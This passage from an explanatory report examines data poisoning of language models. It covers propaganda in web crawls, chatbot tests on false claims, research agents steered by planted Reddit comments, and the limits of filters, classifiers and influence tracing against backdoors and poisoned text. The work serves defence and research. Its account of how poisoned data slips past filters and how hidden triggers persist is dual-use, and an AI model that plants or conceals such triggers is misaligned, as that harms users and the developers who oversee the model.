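before any filtering. That is less than a seventh of the 150 million needed for a poison rate of 0.001% in a 15-trillion-token corpus. The network also spreads its effort over many stories. If every one of the 40,000 pages repeated one of the 207 false claims, each claim would have fewer than 200 pages on average. That might be enough for an obscure story that nobody else has written about, but it seems far too little for a subject as widely covered as the war in Ukraine. The danger may be greater in languages with less text, as DFRLab says, and its count covers only the English site.

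The audit also cites the 250-document experiment, but that planted a trigger, not a belief.

#### A search for 306 domains

Brandizzi, who works on training data for language models, reports much larger numbers in *The Digital Poisoners*. Brandizzi searched 29.1 billion Common Crawl documents for 306 domains that DFRLab and the security company Recorded Future had linked to the network. The search found 3,783 documents from 2013, about 880,000 from 2020 and almost 2 million from 2024.

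Most of these documents are probably not propaganda from the network. The network did not exist before 2022, so it cannot have produced the pages from 2013 or 2020. When Brandizzi compared the texts with typical propaganda phrases, only about 2.68% qualified as "hardcore propaganda". If that share holds for 2024, the year's total falls to about 53,000. About a third of the documents were in Ukrainian and another third in Slovak. Ukraine and Slovakia both have established news outlets with "Pravda" in their names, which the list of domains may have included by mistake. Brandizzi left out English for lack of computing power, so the results cannot be checked against DFRLab's.

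Brandizzi also searched Nemotron, a curated dataset from Nvidia, and found 30 matching documents per million in its high-quality part but two per million in its low-quality part. Brandizzi takes this as a sign that quality filters have trouble recognising subtle propaganda. That may well be right, because these filters score pages on how they are written, not on whether they are true. But many of the matches could also be ordinary newspaper articles, which a quality filter is supposed to keep, and that would produce the same pattern.

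### Text that a model has memorised

Finding a page in Common Crawl does not prove that any model learned from it. DFRLab therefore tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open-weight model from Meta, by giving it the opening sentence of a known article and checking whether it continued with the rest. A base model has had no post-training, so it continues whatever text it receives. If it reproduces a long and specific passage, that passage was almost certainly in its training data.

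Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the Pravda network published most of its articles, so DFRLab could not run the test on Pravda and used older material instead.

| Material | What Common Crawl had stored | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An RT article of January 2023 about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
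| Articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Glassbridge's news articles | Pages without any article text | No |
| A press release from the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN on a Glassbridge site | The full text | Yes, almost word for word |

Glassbridge is Google's name for a group of connected Chinese public relations firms that distribute Chinese state media under other names. Their sites load each article with a script, so Common Crawl saved only empty pages for the articles. The sites also carry paid press releases as plain text, which Common Crawl did save, including one advertising a CGTN documentary about the Iraq War. Llama could also give the phone numbers and addresses of firms that had made announcements on these sites.

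The text therefore affected training in the two cases where the model reproduced it. But the model may have learned it from copies other than those DFRLab found, because companies send press releases to many websites at once and other sites may have copied the RT article. Memorising an article also does not mean that a model will present its claims as true. A model that can finish RT's article may be equally able to finish one refuting it, and the test does not show what a chatbot built on the model would say about the laboratories.

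The Doppelgänger result suggests that volume alone achieves little. The campaign had hundreds of times as many stored pages as the RT article had copies, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of those pages. Meta's filters may have removed them, or each page may have appeared too few times for the model to memorise it. The RT article appeared at least 17 times.

### How often chatbots repeat the network's claims

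NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Copilot, on 15 false claims from the Pravda network. It asked each chatbot about each claim in three ways: as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from somebody trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.6% of the 450 responses, refuted it in 48.2% and gave no useful answer in 18.2%.

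The 33% figure may overstate the network's effect, though news reports have often treated it as a measure of that effect. About 151 of the 450 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 answers linked to the network's articles, so at least 95 of the false answers contained no link to the network. Two of the ten chatbots never list sources, which explains some of the gap. In other cases, the chatbot may have found the claim on one of the sites that the network copies from.

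When a chatbot cited the Pravda network, it had retrieved the page. One answer cited a Pravda article about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump, dated 20 February 2025, only two weeks before NewsGuard published its results on 6 March. The network's English site had only 37 pages in Common Crawl a few months earlier, so models of that time could have learned very little from it through that archive. The companies' own crawlers might have collected more, but the audit contains no evidence of an effect on training.

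NewsGuard regularly tests chatbots on false claims in the news, including claims from outside the Pravda network. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, which NewsGuard attributes to the spread of web search. The share of answers that refuted the claims must therefore have risen too, from 51% to 65%.

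The monthly results vary a lot. According to NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025), the rate was 20% the month before it reached 35%. Chatbots are unlikely to have become so much worse in a few weeks, so the difference probably comes from the claims NewsGuard chose.

The most recent large test had a better result. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (August 2026) describes an experiment by NewsGuard and NPR, the American public radio network. They wrote 30 questions about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread since December 2025. The test covered six chatbots and four search engines (Abu-Fadel, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*, 2026). One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery in Kyiv. Russia had in fact shelled it, and every chatbot identified the mistake. On average,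 the chatbots refuted the false story about three quarters of the time. They did better than ordinary search results, while the AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse.

### Manipulation or missing information?

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, dispute NewsGuard's explanation. They argue that chatbots cite the Pravda network mainly on topics where reliable sources have published little or nothing, known as data voids. A chatbot that searches for such a topic finds the propaganda because there is little else to find.

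In April 2025, researchers put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. Five were about claims from NewsGuard's report, three were about well-known Russian claims, such as whether NATO forces were fighting in Ukraine, and five were about details that appeared only in Pravda stories. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 of these, or 5%, supported a false claim.

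The chatbots cited the network in 34 answers (8%), and only four of those used it to support a false claim. They never cited it for the three well-known claims. Alyukov and colleagues reason that if the network had influenced the models broadly, its pages would have appeared for those claims too.

In the same study, Gemini gave two thirds of the answers that supported a false claim, yet it never cited a Pravda page. Those answers could have come from other websites, from training or from guesswork. The researchers think guesswork is unlikely to be the main cause, partly because different chatbots made the same mistakes, but they say they cannot rule it out.

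#### Why the rates differ

Published rates run from 5% to about 70%, and most of the variation probably comes from differences in the questions asked. The highest figure is from *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index, which assesses news sites for disinformation. Its researchers deliberately chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage and analysed 128 answers each from Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large.

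| Test | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each asked neutrally, as if true, and as a request for misinformation | 33.6% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 neutral yes-or-no questions, some on well-known claims | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR, August 2026 | 30 questions about recent false stories from three countries | About 75% refuted the story |
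| GDI, October 2026 | Questions on topics with little reliable coverage | 70% and 71% repeated contested or false claims |

The wording of the question also matters. When NewsGuard asked why President Volodymyr Zelensky had banned Truth Social, Trump's social network, six of ten chatbots explained the ban, which never happened. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it. *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, an appendix by Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), shows that this version produced no citations of the Pravda network. NewsGuard doesn't give separate results for its three styles of question, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the false answers came from requests for misinformation. Leading questions cannot explain all of them, because four chatbots also said yes when NewsGuard asked neutrally whether Ukrainian soldiers had burned the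 effigy of Trump.

The scoring rules explain less of the difference. NewsGuard counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a claim with only a warning to be careful, while Alyukov and colleagues counted only answers that confirmed the claim. About ten of the answers that cited Pravda described "conflicting reports" instead. Adding them would raise the rate from 5% to about 7.5%. There may have been similar answers that did not cite Pravda.

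The two studies differ mostly on what the chatbots did with the network's pages. Their figures for how often answers linked to the network are much closer, at 12% for NewsGuard and 8% for Alyukov and colleagues. Alyukov and colleagues also ran their test almost seven weeks after NewsGuard's report, which gave companies time to block the sites and journalists time to refute the stories. In an informal retest that the University of Technology Sydney published in November 2025 (UTS, 2025), ChatGPT and Copilot rejected both the Truth Social story and the effigy story and linked to fact-checks.

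#### Voids that somebody fills

Missing information and manipulation can both contribute when an AI system repeats propaganda. Many of the network's stories are invented, such as the claim that Zelensky spent €14.2 million of military aid on a retreat that Hitler used to visit. No reliable source addresses such a story before it is invented, so a new lie starts out in a data void. Similarly, according to an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, propagandists exploit data voids by spreading a story through fringe sites until AI systems pick it up, and some also target those systems deliberately.

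Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could target data voids but doubt that the Pravda network does, because its operators translate pro-Kremlin material in bulk whether or not Western media have covered the subject. Their argument about how the operators choose material is good, but the network's pages can still fill a void by accident. Either way, a developer could remove those pages by blocking the network's domains, but the chatbot would still lack a reliable source on the subject.

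The hot-dog hoax of February 2026 shows how easily one person can fill a gap in the information available online. In the passage that Schneier quotes, the journalist says he spent 20 minutes on his article about tech reporters at a made-up eating contest. It fooled Google's Gemini app, Google's AI search summaries and ChatGPT, but not Claude. Some of the answers noted that the article might be a joke. After the journalist added a line saying that it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to take it more seriously for a while. As in the rabies hoax, the article affected what the chatbots retrieved, not their training. One page was enough because no other source ranked reporters by hot-dog eating.

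### Selling products through Reddit

People already discuss restaurants and diet supplements at length, so companies that want chatbots to recommend their products rarely face a topic with little written about it. They can instead add a comment to a discussion that AI systems already read. 404 Media has reported on firms such as RedRover, which advertises that it will mention a client's brand on Reddit to change AI search results. The moderators of r/biohackers, a forum about self-experimentation, banned discussion of peptides, a type of compound that some people take as supplements, because they could not keep up with the fake posts from sellers. One moderator described a thread in which a supposedly ordinary user asked for advice about cholesterol, posted screenshots from an app, and added a link to the app after other people had replied. The moderator believes the app's makers were responsible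 for the thread and used bots to write some of the comments.

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026), the research that 404 Media reported in June 2026, measures how well this can work on research agents, which run many web searches and then write a report with sources. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents. Between 17% and 23% of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where anyone can post, such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook. The same pages kept coming up for different questions on the same topic, so a seller does not need to guess a user's exact question.

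The researchers posted nothing online, to avoid misleading real people. Instead, their software intercepted the search results before they reached the agent and added about 13 words praising an invented product or service to the summary of one popular page. The doctored page appeared in 57% to 76% of runs. In those runs, the agent's report mentioned the invented name 38% to 51% of the time, which is the figure most often quoted. Across all runs, the rate was 22% to 37%.

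When the doctored page turned up, the agents recommended an invented brunch restaurant in 30% to 89% of reports but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers suspect that the language model is more sceptical of an unknown currency. They also added a longer passage to full Reddit discussions, where it made up at most 4% of the text the agents retrieved. The agents still mentioned the invented name in 30% to 53% of the runs in which they retrieved the passage.

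After moderators told them that sellers were already doing this, the researchers tested 460 questions about supplements, most of which the US Food and Drug Administration had not approved. A single doctored source got a nonexistent compound into 46 of the reports (10%).

These results may overstate the risk for commercial products. All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was old by 2026, and the researchers assumed that no moderator would remove the comment. They could not test the research agents from Google and OpenAI without posting false text on the real web, so they looked at which sources those agents cited. Sites where anyone can post made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's agent, but only 0.4% (three out of 748) of those from OpenAI's. OpenAI's agent may have read more such pages than it cited, but it appears to rely on them much less than Google's does.

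These experiments affected only retrieval. Sellers' comments can also end up in a training corpus, but no published study has traced a real marketing campaign into the training of a commercial model.

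## Filtering poisoned text by its content

Developers can look for poisoned text by examining what a page says or by checking where it came from. Filters that examine the text can catch poisoned pages on a website that has never published any before. But developers designed most current filters to remove badly written pages, so they can miss false pages that are well written.

A filter's recall is the share of poisoned documents it catches. Its false positive rate is the share of clean documents it wrongly flags.

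### How accurate a filter has to be

Suppose a corpus has a billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a filter has 99% recall and a false positive rate of 0.1%. It flags

250 × 0.99 ≈ 248 poisoned documents

999,999,750 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000,000 clean documents.

Only about one flagged document in 4,000 is poisoned. Reviewing every flagged document for one minute would take more than 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work, so the filter is useless for finding out who planted the text. For half the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in four million.

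A developer who uses the same filter to delete all flagged text without reading it loses only 0.1% of the corpus. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes the same imbalance for poison in retrieved pages and recommends treating a detector's alerts as candidates for closer inspection.

Even filters with good published results have false positive rates well above 0.1%. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports an average recall of 98.4% and an average false positive rate of 5.4% on 19 poisoned collections of pictures and captions. At that rate, a filter run on a billion clean documents would wrongly remove 54 million of them.

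A filter does not have to catch everything. Souly and colleagues' models learned no backdoor from 100 poisoned documents. If 100 are harmless and a corpus starts with N, the developer needs

recall ≥ 1 − 100 / N

| Poisoned documents before filtering | Recall needed to leave no more than 100 |
|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

A mediocre filter would therefore stop the smallest attack that worked in that experiment, but not one ten times larger. The limit of 100 documents comes from one gibberish backdoor, and other behaviours may need more or fewer.

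A filter with lower recall is enough to protect against overall degradation, which takes far more poisoned text. If 1% of a corpus is junk, a filter that catches 90% of it leaves about 0.1%. The remaining junk does about as much harm, by Subramanyam and colleagues' formula, as making the corpus 0.1% smaller.

Developers can combine filters. If two filters each catch 80% of the poisoned text and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4% gets past both. But their mistakes often overlap because many filters measure some form of fluency. Each extra filter also removes more clean text.

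### Rules and duplicate removal

Simple rules on length, symbols and repetition use the least computing power of any filter. They need no AI model, so ordinary processors can apply them to billions of pages while extracting the text.

Filtering rules work best against text that does not look like prose, such as the output of some tools for trapping crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues ran 2,000 pages from one such tool, iocaine, through a standard set of rules. The rules accepted 36.3% of the pages, compared with 98.3% of real web text from FineWeb. FineWeb's extraction program found no article text in 1,999 of the 2,000 pages.

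The filters do not test whether a page is true, and they removed most of the poison by removing technical documentation in general. A single formatting rule accounted for 97.2% of the Poison Fountain prose that the filters removed, and it removed genuine documentation even more often. FineWeb's pipeline kept 1.6% of the campaign's imitation documentation and only 0.3% of genuine documentation from seven open-source projects.

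The prose that passed the filter was no more accurate than the campaign's prose overall. Zhang and colleagues had checked 158 of the prose documents by hand and found errors in 70%. The pipeline kept 27 of the 158, and 23 of those (85%) contained errors. The sample is too small to show that filtering raised the share of documents with errors.

Deduplication software computes a short signature from the word sequences in each page and looks for matches, because a billion documents form about 500 million billion pairs, far too many to compare directly. This works well against campaigns in which many people post the same false claim in the same words. It also works on traps that reuse their pages. For example, only 55 of the 179 pages that Common Crawl had stored from a blogger's home-made tarpit were different, and one page appeared under 13 addresses.

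Duplicate removal is much less effective against software that writes new text for every visit. Only 16 of the 525 pages that Common Crawl had stored from Poison Fountain and the Nepenthes maze were copies. It also made no difference to the planted comments that Graf and colleagues tested, presumably because each comment was on a page with a different article. It does not remove backdoor documents that have only the trigger in common.

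### Perplexity

A perplexity filter measures how surprising a text is to a reference model, usually a small one. For a text of n tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. Some papers, including *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), leave out the exponential, which changes the scores but not how the texts rank. The developer drops every page that scores above a chosen threshold.

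This takes little computing power. A model needs about two calculations per parameter to read a token and about six to train on it. If a 100-million-parameter model reads a corpus intended for a 100-billion-parameter model, the cost relative to training is

(2 × 100 million) / (6 × 100 billion) ≈ 0.03%.

Perplexity is good at detecting random characters and scrambled sentences, so it could catch a gibberish backdoor or a crude attempt to degrade a model overall. When Zhang and colleagues removed the HTML code from newly generated Nepenthes pages, only about 1% passed their perplexity filter. With the code left in, up to 68.1% passed, because HTML is so predictable that it lowers the average perplexity. Developers should therefore extract the text before measuring its perplexity.

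A short stretch of nonsense in a long, normal page can also leave the page's average score almost unchanged. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* therefore splits each text in two and checks the higher of the two parts' scores and the difference between them. This might work on documents like those of Souly and colleagues, which began with ordinary text and ended with random tokens.

Perplexity filters work poorly against fluent falsehoods. Poison Fountain's prose had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb, so the poison was generally more predictable to the model than real web pages. A cutoff that removed half of the campaign's prose would also remove more than half of FineWeb.

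Filtering by perplexity works no better on fluent poison in fine-tuning data. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), the biased answers had an average perplexity of 7.8 and the harmless ones 14.1. A cutoff that caught 15% of the poisoned examples in *Thought-Transfer* (2026) also removed 18% of the clean ones. According to *PoisonedParrot* (2025), removing most of its poison this way would also remove most of the clean data.

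Much of the reputation of perplexity filters comes from older research on small text classifiers, where the trigger was often a rare word inserted into a film review. When Zhang and colleagues tested a set of such reviews, adding the trigger lowered the share that passed their individual filters by only 3.4 percentage points. The perplexity filter caused all of that drop, and the published pipelines they rebuilt do not use one.

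### Quality classifiers

Most developers already use a quality classifier to pick out the best pages, so any poison it catches costs them nothing extra.

These classifiers can give high scores to poison that resembles good writing. DCLM's classifier scored 42.6% of Poison Fountain's prose above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English pages from an unfiltered crawl. DCLM's full pipeline removed nearly all of the prose, but only because of steps that run before the classifier. Another classifier, which rates how educational a page is, gave the campaign's prose an average score of 1.21, compared with 1.14 for FineWeb.

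A classifier's scores can also be meaningless for text unlike its training examples. DCLM's classifier scored 89.7% of iocaine's pages above the threshold, although they contain no articles. In the full pipeline, the language check and the simple rules removed all of these pages before the classifier ran, so simple filters remain useful even when a trained one follows.

Zhang and colleagues also tried three sets of poison that had changed a model's behaviour in earlier research: the film reviews, some computer code and some chatbot answers. In every comparison, the poisoned documents passed at a rate within 6.4 percentage points of their clean originals.

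#### Training a classifier for one subject

A developer who knows what kind of text to look for can train a classifier to find it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* to keep 6.9-billion-parameter models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They searched every document for a list of suspicious terms and sent any document containing at least two of them to a small text classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled examples.

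The keyword search cleared most documents, so the classifier read only 8.42% of the pretraining data. It used about 0.83% as much computing power as training the model. Filtering more than 400 million documents took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* announcement. At that speed, a billion documents would take just under four days.

Models trained without the flagged text resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons from the training data. This lowered a model's accuracy on a test of harmful abilities by 33%, measured relative to random guessing.

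Poisoned pages are harder to filter out by content than pages about a particular subject, because a page with the wrong opening year for a bridge uses almost the same words as a page with the right one. Content filtering should work better on a known hoax. For example, a developer could collect every page that mentions both JD Vance and rabies, then train a classifier to separate pages that repeat the hoax from news reports about it.

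A developer may not have to discard a whole page to remove the poisoned text in it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing only the unwanted tokens suppressed an ability as effectively as removing whole documents, with less harm to abilities the developer wanted to keep. If this also holds for poisoned text, a developer could delete a planted comment and keep the article above it.

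### Review by a language model

A larger language model can check each document for the signs of poisoning described in its instructions. In principle, this can catch anything visible in the text, including false claims, faulty code and strange phrases that might be triggers.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on 322 Poison Fountain documents, about half of them code. Three researchers read every document, looking for invented functions, misuse of real ones, false facts and broken logic. They found at least one error in 68.0% of the documents and agreed closely with one another. Six language models then received the same instructions. The last column below shows how closely each model agreed with the researchers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

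| Model | Documents it called faulty | Same verdict as the researchers | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 59.6% | 80% | 0.57 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 63.0% | 80% | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.6% | 77% | 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (261 documents only) | 69.3% | 74% | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 73% | 0.31 |
| GLM-4-32B | 38.2% | 55% | 0.16 |

The table allows a rough estimate of recall for the best model. The researchers called 219 documents faulty, Kimi-K2 called 192 faulty, and they disagreed about 64. They must therefore have agreed on about 173 faulty documents:

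recall ≈ 173 / 219 ≈ 79%

false positive rate ≈ (192 − 173) / (322 − 219) ≈ 18%.

A filter with an 18% false positive rate would remove 180 million of every billion clean documents. The rate on ordinary web pages may well be lower, since even the error-free documents in this test came from Poison Fountain. Stronger models would probably do better, but they cost more to run.

The models were worst at detecting errors that only show up when one reads the whole document. None flagged misuse of a real function in more than 28.6% of documents, while the researchers found it in 40.4%. The models were better at detecting invented names and false facts, which a reader can check one at a time.

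Poison that looks like ordinary training data is even harder to detect. In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026), a language model checked each example for relevance, safety, privacy and other criteria, and caught 4.1% of the poisoned ones. The study also tested three programs that look for unusual text, using nine settings in total. The best setting caught 40% of the poisoned examples, and most of the others caught none.

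Reviewing every page with an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 2.7% as much compute as training a 100-billion-parameter model on the same text. A reviewer as large as the model being trained would take a third as much compute as training, and more if it wrote out its reasons. Review becomes practical if filters that use less compute first select the text for review. If they selected 8.42% of it, as O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list did, the smaller reviewer would take about 0.2% as much compute as training.

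### Checking facts and code

Fact-checking software extracts the statements on a page and looks them up in a database. This is the most direct way to catch false claims, but it can't catch a trigger followed by gibberish. Alber and colleagues' medical checker works this way on a chatbot's answers, and a developer could in principle run something similar over a training corpus. Doing so would probably cost at least as much as having a language model review the text, because a model has to extract the statements first. Nobody seems to have measured the accuracy of this method on a pretraining corpus.

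Many good pages contain false statements, including novels, old textbooks and every news report that debunked the rabies hoax. A checker would have to distinguish pages that assert a claim from pages that only report it.

Databases are also incomplete, so a fact missing from one may still be true. Zhang and colleagues ran into this problem with code. They listed the names of functions and other items in half of The Stack, a large collection of real programs, then checked the other half against the list. The check flagged 61.5% of the genuine names as invented.

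Checking Python code for made-up standard library names did not help much either. The library's contents are fully known, so software can reliably spot such names, but they appeared in only 3.4% of Poison Fountain's Python documents that used the library, compared with 3.8% of the real code. A check for syntax errors would also let nearly all of the campaign's code through, because 99.7% of it was grammatically valid.

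Running the code could reveal broken logic that these checks miss. At one second each, a billion programs would take 10,000 processors about 28 hours, which a large company can afford. But most code on web pages is a fragment, without the files it needs to run or a test of what it should do. A language model could write the missing tests, though mistakes in them would cause more false positives.

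### Looking inside a model

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing a document. Software can record them for every document, group documents with similar activations and flag small, unusual groups. Researchers proposed this method in 2018 for small models that sort data into labelled categories. Examples with the trigger tended to form a separate group within the category the attacker had targeted.

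A web corpus has no such labels, and it contains many small groups of pages that are unusual for innocent reasons, so 250 poisoned documents would be hard to pick out. Recording the activations takes about as much compute as measuring perplexity with the same model. The method is best suited to backdoors, and its accuracy on a full pretraining corpus is unknown.

Activations are more useful when the developer already has samples of the poison. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, hid fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless conversations, then ranked all the texts by how closely their activations resembled those of other known unsafe examples. With an 8-billion-parameter model, this scored 0.989, where 1 means that every unsafe example ranked above every harmless one. The score fell to 0.585 when the harmless data included safe refusals written in a style similar to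 the unsafe examples. Samples of Poison Fountain's text are easy to get, but real technical documentation might lower the score in the same way.

#### Tracing a behaviour back to its documents

Investigators can use influence estimates to look for the training documents responsible for something a model has done, such as giving a suspicious answer. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains that these estimate how adding or removing one training example would change the model's output, without retraining it. The usual method calculates how training on each document would adjust the model's parameters. A document scores highly if its adjustment points in the same direction as one that would make the suspicious answer more likely.

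Tracing a suspicious answer back to the training data could show which pages caused a model to give the wrong opening year for a bridge. It cannot reveal a backdoor that nobody has noticed, because there is no suspicious answer to start from. It is also poorly suited to overall degradation, where millions of pages might each do a tiny amount of harm.

Jiao and colleagues tested how well influence estimates trace facts to training documents. They changed names in the relevant documents, such as Microsoft to Google, so that searching for matching words would not be enough. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the best influence method found 62.6% of the relevant documents in its top 50 results, while keyword search found 31.3%. Comparing activations, which takes less compute than the influence method, found 62.5%.

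Wildguard, an ordinary classifier, worked better on unsafe examples than LESS, a leading influence method. Wildguard scored 0.827, and 0.817 after the researchers added similar-looking refusals. LESS scored 0.627 and 0.372 with the same 8-billion-parameter model.

Influence estimates also require more computing power than any other content check. Calculating the adjustments for a whole training set takes about as much as training on it once, according to the formula in *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025). *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) did this for models of up to 8 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens, about 1% of a 15-trillion-token corpus. It also found that the documents that most influence an answer are not always the ones that state the relevant fact.

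A developer can save effort by using influence only to narrow the search. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) did this for a 400-million-parameter model that summarises text, selecting the 20% of examples with the most influence for a closer check. Estimating influence took less than an hour on one graphics card. In a corpus of a billion documents, however, selecting 20% would still leave 200 million to check.

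### What reading each document can miss

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) showed that some poison in fine-tuning data looks benign in every document, even to a reviewer who knows about the attack. Research quoted in Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) found that a model can also learn harmful general behaviour from innocuous data.

Searching a pretraining corpus for the bad behaviour itself may not be enough either. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 1.4 billion parameters to give a secret response that appeared nowhere in their training text. The poison made up less than 0.005% of the tokens and did not lower the models' scores on standard tests. The researchers produced the poisoned text by mathematical optimisation, so filters for unusual-looking text might still catch it.

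There is no sign that activists have used any of these methods, which take far more skill than posting jokes or serving faulty code. But because the methods exist, a developer cannot prove that a corpus is clean by reading it, no matter how good the reader is. The developer can instead test what a model learns from the corpus.

### Training a small test model

Suppose a developer distrusts part of a corpus, such as all the code from one group of websites. It can train one small model on ordinary text and a second on the same text plus the suspect part, then compare them. Training a 1-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens takes

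6 × 1 billion × 20 billion = 1.2 × 10²⁰ calculations,

while training a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴, or 75,000 times as many. Jiao and colleagues used an even cheaper method to compare training data. They took a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model and continued its training for only 200 steps, on about 100,000 examples.

*Small-to-Large Generalization* found that training data influences small and large models in consistent ways, which gives some reason to trust tests on small models. But as Gu and colleagues warned, small models can miss facts that only a larger model would learn.

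Attacks meant to make a model worse overall are the easiest to test for. If the suspect code makes the second model worse at programming, the developer can leave it out without knowing which files are bad. A false claim shows up only if somebody asks the model about it, and the test may exaggerate the danger if the smaller corpus leaves out most of the correct pages. A backdoor may remain hidden because the tester has to know the trigger to activate it.

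Once a test has revealed a backdoor, the developer might try to find the poisoned documents by splitting the suspect part of the training data in half, training a model on each half and repeating the process with the half whose model still has the backdoor. Twenty rounds would narrow a million documents down to one, but each split also divides the poisoned documents. If 250 of them are spread evenly, each half has about 125 and each quarter about 62. In Souly and colleagues' experiment, 100 poisoned documents had no effect, so the search could fail after two rounds. Repeating the documents during training might help, though nobody seems to have tested that.

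### Searching a finished model for triggers

Trying every possible trigger is practical only for very short ones. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion sequences of three. At a million attempts per second, the pairs would take about 42 minutes and the sequences of three about four years. The developer must also recognise when a trigger has worked. Software can easily detect a sudden switch to gibberish, but not a small security flaw in otherwise normal code.

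A developer that has kept its training corpus can use it to shorten the list of possible triggers. If a backdoor needs more than 100 poisoned documents, its trigger must appear in more than 100 documents. The developer could therefore skip most strings that occur only a few times and first test unusual strings that appear in more than 100 documents. This method would miss a trigger that is a common phrase, and nobody has published a test of it on a full-sized corpus.

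Another approach is to look for signs that a backdoor is active. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) reports that different backdoors in a model share some internal features. The researchers trained a simple classifier on ten features from one known backdoor to separate prompts with a trigger from clean ones. This could help a company monitor a chatbot in use, but the classifier can't detect a backdoor until someone types the trigger.

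Developers can also audit a model by questioning it. Draganov and colleagues had one language model question the suspect model over several turns and another judge the answers. For open-weight models, they also wrote the first words of an answer, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. These audits sometimes detected the poisoning, but did worse when the behaviour depended on a trigger.

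Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a self-described rough research note, discusses whether a developer could remove a trigger without finding it. The developer could plant ten known triggers and train the model to ignore them, hoping that it also stops responding to the unknown one. Alternatively, the developer could plant a master phrase that overrides all other triggers and include it in every conversation. Both remain open research questions. Forethought thinks developers have a much better chance against poisoning if they also keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, because they can then filter the data before training and re-examine it if an audit finds a problem.

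## Detecting a campaign by its sources and timing

A web page that gives the wrong opening year for a bridge looks like any other page about the bridge. But if five hundred such pages appear within two weeks on websites that share a server, their timing and shared server can reveal the campaign.

To detect a campaign, a developer needs a record of each document's provenance: where it came from, when a crawler collected it and, if possible, who wrote it. Common Crawl stores each page's web address, collection time and server IP address. Near-identical pages on unrelated sites are one of the clearest signs of a campaign. Removing duplicates destroys that evidence unless the developer keeps a count of the copies, so developers should look for patterns first.

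### Domain reputation and blocklists

A blocklist is the easiest check to run. The developers of Dolma 3 and JoyAI-LLM Flash already drop pages from sites known for spam or malware. Adding an entry for r/poisonai could remove every post there, but not the copies on other sites, such as the WKNA News page about rabies.

Blocklists lag behind new sites because a domain name costs only a few dollars. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found far more tarpit text on two sites that nobody had reported than on all the sites that Reddit users had named. Both sites belonged to iocaine's developer, so checking a known operator's other websites can find pages that a blocklist misses.

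Some developers may prefer to score websites by age and past behaviour, but whoever buys an expired domain inherits its reputation. Carlini and colleagues note that criminals already exploit this by buying expired domains, such as those of defunct banks. A developer can reduce the risk by checking registration records and treating a domain that has changed hands as new.

Blocklists can also exclude honest publishers, such as the newspapers that may be on Brandizzi's list of Pravda domains. A rule against new websites would exclude honest ones too, and a score based on links from other sites would favour large English-language sites.

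### Shared links and servers

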